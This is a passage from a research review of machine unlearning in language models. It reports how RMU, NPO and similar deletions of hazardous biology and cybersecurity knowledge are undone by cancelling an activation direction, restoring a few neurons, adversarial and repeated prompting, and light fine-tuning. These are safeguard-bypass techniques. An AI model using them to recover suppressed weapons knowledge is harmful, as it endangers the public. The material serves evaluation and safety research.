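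The target direction in RMU is arbitrary, but some newer methods aim at something more specific. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to choose what to suppress, then trains the suppression into the weights. Earlier attempts adjusted an autoencoder's features while the model was running, so anyone with the weights could leave the adjustment out.

### What RMU achieved in 2024

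Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. On the smallest, Zephyr-7B, they compared it with three older methods: LLMU (which relies on gradient ascent), SCRUB and SSD. General knowledge is measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and university subjects, and conversation by MT-Bench, which grades a model's replies in a dialogue. All scores except the conversation grade are percentages.

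| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
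| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

The older methods did badly both at removing hazardous knowledge and at preserving the model's other abilities. LLMU lowered the biology score by only four points, while the model's conversation grade fell to the bottom of the scale. RMU brought all three models' scores most of the way down to chance and lowered their general knowledge scores by at most two points.

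A low score doesn't settle whether the knowledge is gone, so Li and colleagues also looked inside the models. For each layer, they trained a probe on half the WMDP questions to pick the right option out of four, then tested it on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, and the researchers took this as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge.

A simple probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the probe can also fail when the information is present but obscured by noise, which RMU adds. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that, because RMU alters only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

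### Cancelling one direction

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, tested that suspicion in a few days' work on Zephyr-7B and its unlearned version. They gave both models the same hazardous questions and compared the residual streams. The streams were nearly identical through the early layers, then diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, where RMU had measured its losses. The signal in the unlearned model also jumped in size there.

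This suggested a simple account of RMU. On hazardous text the model adds a large vector of junk to the residual stream, and on other text it does nothing unusual. If so, removing the junk should bring the model back. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk direction by averaging the difference between the two models' signals at the last token of each hazardous question. Then they ran the unlearned model and deleted that direction from its signals:

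$$a' = a - (\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot a)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

Here $a$ is the signal at some point in the network, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the estimated junk direction, scaled to length 1, and $\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot a$ measures how much of the signal lies along that direction. The new signal $a'$ has no component in that direction and is otherwise unchanged. Biology and cybersecurity each had their own direction, and the researchers removed both at once.

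The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the points it had lost to RMU in biology and about 45% of those it had lost in cybersecurity. Applied to the results that Li and colleagues published, these recovery rates would mean scores of roughly 54% in biology and 35% in cybersecurity.

The researchers used the original model to find the direction, but the intervention is unlikely to have supplied the recovered answers. A single direction, averaged over many questions, can't hold the answers to hundreds of others, so most of the recovered answers must have still been in the unlearned weights. An attacker would need both models to repeat this exact procedure, but for an open-weight model, the original is often public too.

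The part that did not come back is harder to explain. When prompted for the mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral, the original model gave one, the RMU model output the word "The" and a string of blank lines, and the repaired model output a fluent statement that no such mutation was known. Since the repaired model still failed to give the mutation, the junk was not the only problem.

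Arditi and Chughtai guess that RMU repurposes existing neurons. Its code changes only an MLP neuron's output weights, which determine what the neuron writes to the residual stream, and not the weights that determine when it fires. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on virology would still fire on virology, but would now write junk. Cancelling the junk would remove that output without restoring the useful one. Their preliminary attempts to check this were inconclusive. If they are right, RMU does remove some knowledge, in that the output weights no longer hold it, but less than the score suggests.

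One WMDP author wondered in a reply whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a more robust kind of refusal. RMU's main effect seems closer to refusal, because the model recognises the hazardous subject and then produces incoherent output, while most of the knowledge it would have used remains in the model.

### The same test on other methods

In 2026 a researcher repeated the test on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on biology before unlearning. Four versions used RMU, NPO, gradient ascent with a retain term, and IDK-AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know. The other two combined RMU and NPO with ILU, an addition meant to help the deletion survive later training.

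| Method | Share of the loss regained | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after cancelling a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64% | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 61% | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 57% | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDK-AP | 19% | 34.9 | 42.1 |
| NPO with ILU | none confirmed | 27.2 | |
| Gradient ascent | none confirmed | 26.4 | |

The RMU results agree with the earlier ones, on a different model. Cancelling random directions had no significant effect, and general knowledge scores stayed flat, so the recovery was specific to the direction and the subject. The other results are harder to interpret. The NPO version regained the largest share but wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its better score may be weak evidence of what a user could learn from it. For each method except the two based on RMU, the researcher tried 16 ways of extracting the direction, and the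 table gives the best result, which somewhat overstates the recovery.

The researcher then had the repaired RMU models explain the answers they had newly got right. In a small sample, only 40% of the explanations supported the chosen answer for plain RMU, and 47% for RMU with ILU. The others contradicted it, rambled, or gave no support. The same models also gave sound explanations for only 60% to 63% of the questions they had answered correctly all along, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning rather than the attempt to undo it. These results suggest that the multiple-choice score overstates how much usable knowledge returns, but that a substantial amount does return.

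The replication also ruled out the possibility that the model was refusing biology questions it could otherwise answer, at least for RMU with ILU. In many models, refusals depend on a separate direction in the model's activations. Cancelling that direction in this version cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the biology score didn't rise.

### Fourteen of 23 models

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published the broadest look inside unlearned models in November 2026, through Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, as part of their work on neurons described earlier. They used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to examine 23 publicly available models from which other people had deleted knowledge. Most of these deletions had worked by the standard test. Infobae reports that accuracy had dropped towards chance while general performance held up.

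The standard test shows the model a question with four lettered options and checks which letter it gives the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 unlearned models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Random guessing would rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time, so "most" is well above chance. It doesn't prove knowledge for every question, because a model with some general computing knowledge could sometimes rank the right answer first just because it sounds the most natural. But that is unlikely to explain a majority of the questions in 14 models.

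*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It evaluated eight methods on three model families and concluded that unlearned models generally do not hide knowledge by changing how they format the answer, because their written answers and underlying probabilities mostly agreed. The disagreement may arise from comparing different probabilities. A method that disrupts the choice between four answer letters would lower both the accuracy of the written answers and the probability of the right letter, but the model could still assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer.

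Shone and Dunlap went further than counting and looked for what had changed in the neurons. They found two mechanisms.

The deletion methods that score best on the standard test work like a back door, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour when it appears in the input. Here the trigger is cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on everything else. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. Arditi and Chughtai had seen something very similar in RMU two years earlier.

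After training with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO that drops the comparison with the original model) or TAR (a method built to resist retraining), the model instead seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, these methods amplify neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, by a factor of 3 to 50 in most cases and by hundreds with TAR. The damage therefore reaches harmless text as well. The late suppression fits the formulas for gradient ascent and NPO, which penalise a probable answer but don't specify how the model should make it improbable. Suppressing it near the end is apparently an easy solution for the training algorithm to find.

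To check that these neurons were responsible, the researchers restored some of them to their state before unlearning. In several of the models, restoring a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons moved some of the lost answers back into first place, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing.

The comparison with random neurons is weaker evidence than it seems, because there is little to restore in a neuron that unlearning barely changed. The small number of neurons is better evidence, because a few dozen out of 460,000, or roughly one in ten thousand, could hardly store what a model knows about computer attacks. They must have been blocking knowledge held elsewhere in the model.

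The researchers repeated the single-direction test on models unlearned with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. Unlearning had shifted these models' internal signals on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, 凤凰网 reports. These models were presumably not among the 14, because the right answer ranked first on fewer than half the questions before the shift was removed. If so, the figure of 14 understates how many of the 23 models still held the knowledge.

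Shone and Dunlap suspect that the usual tests favour this kind of suppression. Hazardous knowledge overlaps with harmless knowledge, so a method that erased the hazardous part would probably erase some of the rest and get a lower general score. A trigger leaves the knowledge in place and interferes only when the dangerous subject comes up, so the model scores low on WMDP and high on general tests. A developer who compares methods by those two scores, as most papers do, could therefore choose one that only suppresses the knowledge.

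The study covered public research models and none of Anthropic's commercial ones. The count of 14 is based on which answer ranked first, and ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is much easier than producing it unprompted. The researchers did not test whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, writes that the results apply to the particular models and methods examined and do not prove that complete deletion is impossible.

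### Networks that researchers can read

In all these studies, researchers had to infer from indirect signs whether the knowledge was still there, because nobody can open an eight-billion-weight model and point to where it stores a fact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* by studying networks small enough to read.

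Their networks have two layers and learn to evaluate logical formulas. A typical formula has 16 inputs, each true or false, and four clauses. The first clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true, and the next inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9. The network should answer yes if at least one clause holds. Each clause stands in for a concept in a larger model, and after training the clauses are visible in the weights. Positive neurons have large weights on exactly the inputs that make up a clause. Negative neurons correct for stray inputs that belong to no satisfied clause.

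The researchers chose a clause and deleted it in three ways: gradient ascent, task-vector subtraction, and distillation, in which a fresh network learns to imitate the old one using only examples that don't involve the target. They tuned every method until the network no longer recognised the target clause at all but still recognised the others, so all three deletions were perfect by any test of behaviour.

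They then compared the weights for the target clause before and after, using cosine distance, where 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before and 1 means the new direction is unrelated to the old one. Finally, they trained the networks again and counted how many passes through the training data each one needed to recognise the clause at least 80% of the time, stopping after 60 passes if it had not.

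| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Passes, target examples only | Passes, all examples | Passes, other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs failed) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | all runs failed | all runs failed |

Gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction stopped the network from recognising the clause by shifting the weights very slightly, but they left the pattern that encoded it almost unchanged. Distillation produced a new network with no trace of that pattern.

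The last column is the most surprising, because many of those networks recovered the deleted clause without being shown any examples of it. Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations. The deletion might be shallow, so that almost any disturbance to the weights could undo it. Alternatively, the clauses might be linked inside the network, so that training on the remaining ones moves the deleted one back towards its old form.

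To decide between them, the researchers measured the direction in which the weights moved. Let $d_0$ be the difference between the original weights and the weights after deletion, and let $d_f$ be the change that the later training made. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$, written $d_f^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, and calculated the parallel fraction:

$$\frac{\| d_f^{\parallel} \|}{\| d_f \|}$$

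If the weights moved in random directions, the average for a clause with four inputs would be about 0.4. For networks unlearned by task-vector subtraction, the measured averages were between 0.91 and 1.00, whichever examples the researchers trained on, and gradient ascent gave similar results. The later training moved the weights back along the line on which the deletion had moved them. It did so to the same degree for the deleted clause and the others, and in both kinds of neuron, so it was undoing the deletion as a whole.

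These are toy networks, and a clause with four inputs is far simpler than a working knowledge of exploits. The result still matters for large models because it shows, in networks whose contents are known, that gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction can score perfectly on behavioural tests while leaving the stored concept almost untouched. The deletion did hold in the distilled networks, which relearned the clause only from examples of the clause alone, and that amounts to teaching it afresh. But distillation trains a new network on harmless examples, which for a large language model is close to the expensive retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

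## What can adversarial questions still extract after deletion?

Most of the WMDP scores so far come from the simplest kind of extraction test. The researcher asks each question once, in English, with no conversation before it, and looks only at the letter the model ranks first. A score near 25% means that asking this way doesn't extract the knowledge, but other ways may still work.

One reason is that deletion can leave a model answering every multiple-choice question with the same letter, so that it scores near chance whatever it knows. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) unlearned Zephyr-7B with three variants each of gradient ascent and NPO, then asked all six models WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Five of the six scored exactly 26.57%, probably because all five gave the same letter every time and that letter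 was correct for 26.57% of the questions.

The standard test also checks only the model's most likely answer. Two ways to examine the others are to rank the answer texts by probability, as Shone and Dunlap did, and to sample many replies at random. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) asked a model unlearned with SimNPO plain questions about invented authors, and it revealed 2% of the answers. When they sampled its replies to a fixed attack prompt, 18.5% of the answers appeared within ten samples and 45.3% within a thousand.

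### Invented authors

On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research described a larger test in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, wrote both the post and the paper it was based on, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026).

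The facts came from TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and had nothing to do with weapons. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on all of them and then made it unlearn two of the authors, or 40 questions. They used NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, a relative of NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers. The usual TOFU score, Forget Quality, compares the unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model never trained on the two authors, and 1 is the best result. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all scored above 0.91, and RMU scored 0.765.

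The researchers then asked each question in eight adversarial ways, including role play, false claims of authority, hypothetical framing and multiple choice. Another language model scored each of the 1,280 replies from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The success rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. The press figure is therefore the result for RMU, the worst of the four methods, and the average across all four was about 77%.

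Questions that used false authority or fake system instructions succeeded most often, 86.6% of the time on average. But requests with almost no disguise still succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so Forget Quality seems to have missed knowledge that could be extracted with hardly any attack. Multiple-choice questions succeeded least often, at 45% to 70%, which is a problem for research on hazardous knowledge because it relies mostly on multiple-choice tests.

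These rates depend on the judge, which made some clear mistakes. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the judge gave 0.739 to a reply that described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by pointing out that its scores have a correlation of 0.924 with a measure of shared wording. This is weak reassurance, because a wrong answer that echoes the question also shares a lot of wording with the right one. The researchers compare the attack results only with the model before deletion. Running the same attacks on a model that had never learned about the two authors would show how often the judge mistakes a plausible guess for a leak.

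The 84.3% figure seems the least reliable of the four results. All three RMU replies in the audit scored between 0.189 and 0.214, close to the cut-off. The human reader found a partial leak in one and no leak in the other two, in which the model had made up a career in computer programming for the author. Three hand-picked replies can't show how common this was.

Gupta and colleagues adapted their attack from REBEL, which Rybak and colleagues published in February. Other researchers had already automated such attacks, for instance in the Dynamic Unlearning Attack. In REBEL, one language model rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers, and a judge scores the reply against the hidden answer. The first model then revises the highest-scoring rewrites until one works or the budget of 4,220 prompts per question runs out. Rybak and colleagues also tested REBEL on TOFU, using 400 questions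 and a one-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks in both tests.

| Deletion method | Microsoft's test | REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 72.8 | 36.3 |
| SimNPO | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| AltPO | 75.3 | 30.0 |
| RMU | 84.3 | 16.5 |

REBEL's figures are lower than the Microsoft test's for every method, even though REBEL counted a question as recovered if any of thousands of prompts worked, whereas the Microsoft test counted each of its eight kinds of attack separately. RMU was the leakiest of the four methods in the Microsoft test and the least leaky under REBEL. One likely reason is that Rybak and colleagues used a stricter judge, which classed replies as not leaked even when they scored around 0.8, four times the Microsoft cut-off. They also used a smaller model and a forget set ten times larger, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributed. REBEL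 still recovered 8% to 60% of the answers from the seven models that Rybak and colleagues tested, whereas asking plainly recovered at most 4.75% from any of them.

Translating the questions had much less effect. Gupta and colleagues put their 40 questions to the four models in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. This result is too weak to support the suggestion in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, that language could become a new factor in privacy protection. The model had learned these facts in English, and the researchers give no figure for how well it answered in the other languages before deletion. They also detected leaks by shared wording, which could miss a correct reply in Arabic or Hindi if they compared it with an English answer. Rybak and colleagues cite earlier work in which translated or reworded questions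 recovered a large share of suppressed facts.

### Biology questions

Rybak and colleagues also ran REBEL on 100 of WMDP's biology questions, using six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which another research group had applied unlearning. Two of the unlearning methods, IDK-NLL and IDK-DPO, train a model to say it doesn't know. UNDIAL trains it to imitate a copy of itself that gives the unwanted answers a lower probability. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term. The table shows the percentage of questions whose answers REBEL recovered.

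| Deletion method | Asked plainly | 1,000 samples | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK-NLL | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| IDK-DPO | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 21 | 24 | 31 |

The 93% accuracy may overstate what the unlearned model still knew, because the model that rewrote the questions could see the right answer and the probability that the unlearned model gave to each of the four options. Over thousands of attempts, it could make the right letter the most probable by hinting at the answer. Chance level is also the wrong comparison for the best of several thousand attempts. A useful control would test whether the same search can push a model towards a wrong letter just as easily.

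In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) dropped one automated attack because its prompts often gave away clues or parts of the answer. They kept several others, including one that needs access to the model's weights to work out its prompts, and reported each model's accuracy under the attack that raised it most. Lucky guesses should inflate this figure less than they inflate REBEL's, because it is based on the best attack overall rather than the best prompt for each question.

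The original Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on biology. After deletion with SimNPO, it scored 26.1% when asked plainly and 60.1% under the most effective attack. Attacks raised the score from 27.4% to 62.5% after OrthoGrad, from 29.5% to 54.2% after NPO, and from 33.2% to 49.1% after ELM. After RMU, they raised it only from 25.0% to 28.1%.

The two studies roughly agree on NPO but not on SimNPO, which leaked 33% under REBEL and 60% in the other study. REBEL's results for SimNPO also varied by topic, as it leaked much more than NPO on invented authors and much less on biology. Researchers train each unlearned model separately, with their own settings and forget sets, and these differences may affect leakage as much as the choice of method. A developer can't assume that a method that resisted adversarial questions in one experiment will resist them in a new model.

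### Asking again

Pan and Wang's evaluation, from March 2026, needs no elaborate attack. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, and scored the models by the letter they chose. In one experiment they asked all 1,273 biology questions and then gave the model a second try. Sometimes they just asked it to reconsider. In two other versions they told it when its first answer was wrong, and in one of these they also barred it from choosing the same letter again. These are the percentages for Llama, with correct first answers included in the last two columns:

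| Version | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Told it was wrong | Told it was wrong, first choice barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | 65.5 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 31.9 | 53.8 |
| Pure guessing | 25 | 25 | up to 50 | 50 |

Guessing reaches 50% in the last column because a guesser gets a quarter of the questions right at first and then a third of the rest. The gradient ascent and NPO models scored far above that. The request to reconsider is the most convincing of the three tests because it contains no information about the answer, yet it nearly doubled NPO's score. The effect was much weaker on Zephyr, where the plain NPO version stayed at 25%. It was also weaker for cybersecurity, where Llama with NPO rose only from 26.9% to 33.3%, although the original model scored only 40.7%,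 so there was less to recover.

Some of the recovery may have been in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Gradient ascent and NPO had cut Llama's general knowledge score from 57.4% to 24.8% and 27.7%, respectively. These models were failing at almost everything, so their low biology scores were weak evidence that they had lost biology knowledge in particular.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Before each scored question, the researchers asked the model five others and corrected its mistakes. The NPO version of Llama rose from 25.3% to 31.3% on WMDP biology when the five questions were about biology, and to 31.8% when they were about sociology. Practice with the format apparently helped as much as practice with the subject. The largest gain in this experiment was about ten points, for a version of Zephyr.

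With RMU, by contrast, earlier questions about biology lowered the WMDP score slightly, but they also lowered Llama's general knowledge score from 55.2% to 23.0%. This fits the account that hazardous text triggers RMU's noise. Once biology is in the conversation, the noise seems to disrupt the model's answers to whatever the user asks next.

Pan and Wang also tried to delete the knowledge more thoroughly by making larger changes to the weights with gradient ascent and NPO. The models then recovered less on the second try, but they also almost stopped changing their answers, even when told they were wrong. Pan and Wang call this rigidity and doubt that it reflects deeper erasure.

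### Resisting questions without forgetting

RMU seems mostly to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, though the suppression is hard to undo with questions alone. Diamant and colleagues describe RMU's steady scores as "robust erasure", but the single-direction experiments described earlier restored much of the biology score. General damage also explains some of the resistance. The RMU version of Llama that held at 28% in biology had fallen from 60.1% to 40.2% on general knowledge.

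A successful extraction is therefore good evidence that the knowledge is still there, provided that the prompt didn't supply it, but a failed extraction is much weaker evidence that it is gone. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that its method, JensUn++, resisted adversarial prompts in three small models, whether it deleted four topics together or one after another. The topics were the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The result is encouraging for narrow sets of facts, but it doesn't establish that the facts were removed, and the boundaries of a field like virology are less clear.

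### From a right answer to usable help

None of these tests showed an unlearned model giving working help with a weapon or a computer attack. The tests on real hazardous subjects were multiple-choice, and the tests that asked for written answers were about invented authors. A laboratory procedure depends on getting many connected details right, and a model that picks the correct option 60% of the time may not be able to supply them. The repaired RMU models described earlier often failed to give sound explanations for the answers they had recovered.

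The invented authors are also an imperfect guide because the model learned each of them from 20 short question-and-answer pairs, just before the deletion. A model learns biology from a huge number of overlapping texts, and Gupta and colleagues caution that real information may be more complex and redundant than TOFU's. Redundancy probably makes deletion harder, because a questioner has more ways to reach a fact that the model learned in many forms. So tests on invented facts could understate how much real knowledge survives deletion, and they don't measure how dangerous that knowledge would be.

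### Behind an interface

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can reasonably argue that it doesn't need to defeat every possible prompt, because it can control how people use the model. REBEL's budget allows up to 4,220 prompts for one question, which would stand out in the logs, and the company could cut off the account long before it sent that many. It could also withhold the answer-option probabilities that guided REBEL on the biology questions.

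REBEL's attacker also has the correct answer, which a real attacker usually lacks. The search compares each reply with that answer and keeps the prompts whose replies come closest. Someone who didn't know the answer would get many conflicting replies and have no easy way to tell which was right. They might still check some of them against published papers or, for computer attacks, by running the code.

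The company can also add filters, which are separate classifiers that block dangerous questions and replies. An attacker then has to disguise a request well enough to pass the filter while keeping it clear enough to draw out the suppressed knowledge. If the filter misses a request, the unlearned model may still fail to answer it. Even imperfect suppression is useful alongside filters, and it should stop many casual attempts.

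None of these evaluations put a filter or a limit on attempts in front of the unlearned model, so how much the combination helps is unknown. Limits do little against the simplest methods. Asking a model to reconsider takes one extra message, and some of the Microsoft attacks were barely disguised. A determined attacker can also open more accounts or develop prompts on a similar model elsewhere, and even when each attempt is unlikely to work, the chance that one succeeds grows with repetition. I am wary of any claim that suppression makes filters unnecessary.

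## What comes back when the model is retrained or altered?

Retraining, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights, so it can undo suppression that no prompt gets past. When Diamant and colleagues attacked an RMU model with adversarial prompts, the most effective attack left its biology score at 28.1%, close to chance. When Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, retrained another RMU model on ten harmless examples, its biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

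People who retrain an open-weight model for harmless reasons, such as adapting it to a new language, may bring deleted knowledge back without meaning to.

Retraining can also teach the model the deleted fact, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a developer deletes the founding year of the World Health Organization, and a tester then trains the model on a sentence that gives the year as 1948. If the model answers 1948, it may have recovered the old fact or learned it again from that sentence. Earlier studies tried to tell the two apart by how fast the model learned, since a model should relearn a suppressed fact faster than a new one. But they had no reliable estimate of how fast a model that had really lost the fact would learn it.

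### Scoring only what the retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, got round this by scoring the model on held-out facts, meaning deleted facts that never appear in the retraining data. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the deletion. The deletion has removed the fact if

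$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after deletion would look no different. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so the test approximates it:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest.
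2. Delete all of them from the model.
3. Divide them into five parts and set one aside.
4. Retrain the model on the other four.
5. Score it on the part set aside.

If the score rises, the model must still have stored the held-out facts, because the retraining data contained no clue to them. The method works because the deletion treated all the facts alike. Retraining on some of them weakens whatever was blocking the whole set. Writing $T$ for the facts in the retraining data and $V$ for the held-out ones, the developer's goal is the deletion

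$$U^* = \arg\min_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

which leaves the best possible attacker with the lowest score on $V$, averaged over different ways of dividing the facts.

Deeb and Roger applied three deletion methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They ran the deletion on facts written as plain sentences, then used multiple-choice questions to both retrain and score the model. They set the strength of each deletion so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to keep.

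| Facts | Contents | How the model learned them | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Ordinary training | Above 88% |
| MMLU | School and university questions, grouped so that the groups share little | Ordinary training | Above 88% |
| WMDP | Biology and cybersecurity questions, without overlapping ones | Ordinary training | Above 88% |
| Birthdays | Invented names and years of birth | Fine-tuning just before the deletion | High for RMU, below 35% for the other two |

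The recovery rate is the unlearned model's held-out score as a share of the original model's score after the same retraining. It counts lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 57%, which is still about four-fifths of the original's margin above chance.

Stronger unlearning did not stop the deleted facts from coming back. In their test on dates, Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the deleted facts. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy when they ran the test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

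The measurements are a little rough. Each part had 157 questions, and the researchers divided the questions in two different ways, which leaves an uncertainty of up to 5.5 points. They also tried several learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and reported the best held-out score, which slightly overstates the attacker's success. Both problems are far too small to explain a recovery of this size.

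The held-out design needs questions that are independent of one another, so the researchers cut the WMDP set from 3,260 questions to 785, dropping near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. Nobody can divide the ability to write exploits into five unrelated parts, so the test measures the loss of facts, not capabilities.

As with questioning, a failed recovery is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a successful one is that it remained. If a method blocked each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not unblock the others, even though the model still stored them.

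### The birthdays that stayed deleted

An early version of the paper reported that retraining also recovered the invented birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Once they fixed the data, retraining could no longer recover most of the birthdays after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, though it still could after RMU.

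A recovery rate below 35% is close to the lowest possible. A model that had lost every birthday would still guess a quarter of them correctly by chance, which gives a rate of at least 25%. A control model that had never learned the birthdays reached a best held-out score of 31.2% after retraining. So on this test, these two methods seem to have removed nearly everything.

The test also detected birthdays that were suppressed but still stored in the model. To make a model that they knew still stored the birthdays, Deeb and Roger taught them to the first half of the layers, then ran the deletion only on the second half. The deletion reduced the model's accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

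They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so a later deletion can reverse it cleanly. One dataset is limited evidence. If they are right, though, tests on invented facts can make a deletion method look better than it is, because models learn those facts through fine-tuning but learn virology through ordinary training. TOFU's facts about invented authors also come from fine-tuning and so may have been easier to remove, which makes the leaks that Gupta and colleagues and Rybak and colleagues found more worrying.

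### A few harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: the released RMU model, one trained with NPO, and one given only refusal training, limited to the hazardous subjects, using a standard method called DPO. The table gives their scores on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4%.

| Version | Before retraining | After ten harmless examples | After five hazardous examples |
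|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 47.4 |
| Refusal training | 27.9 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

Ten examples can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so almost all of the improvement must be recovered knowledge, even though there was no held-out set. The harmless examples came from the retain set, which covers topics such as general biology. They lacked the hazardous answers but were probably close to the subject, although the paper calls them unrelated information. All three versions recovered fully with 1,000 of these examples. Training on the ten examples lowered the models' general knowledge scores by less than two points.

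After retraining, the model unlearned with RMU regained about 92% of the points it had lost, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. RMU was therefore less robust to retraining than ordinary refusal training, although one of WMDP's creators had wondered whether it was really a more robust kind of refusal.

### Why harmless data works

In the toy networks of Kodama and colleagues, later training moved the weights back along the same line that deletion had moved them, whichever examples were used. This does not explain why some harmless data does this better than other data in a language model.

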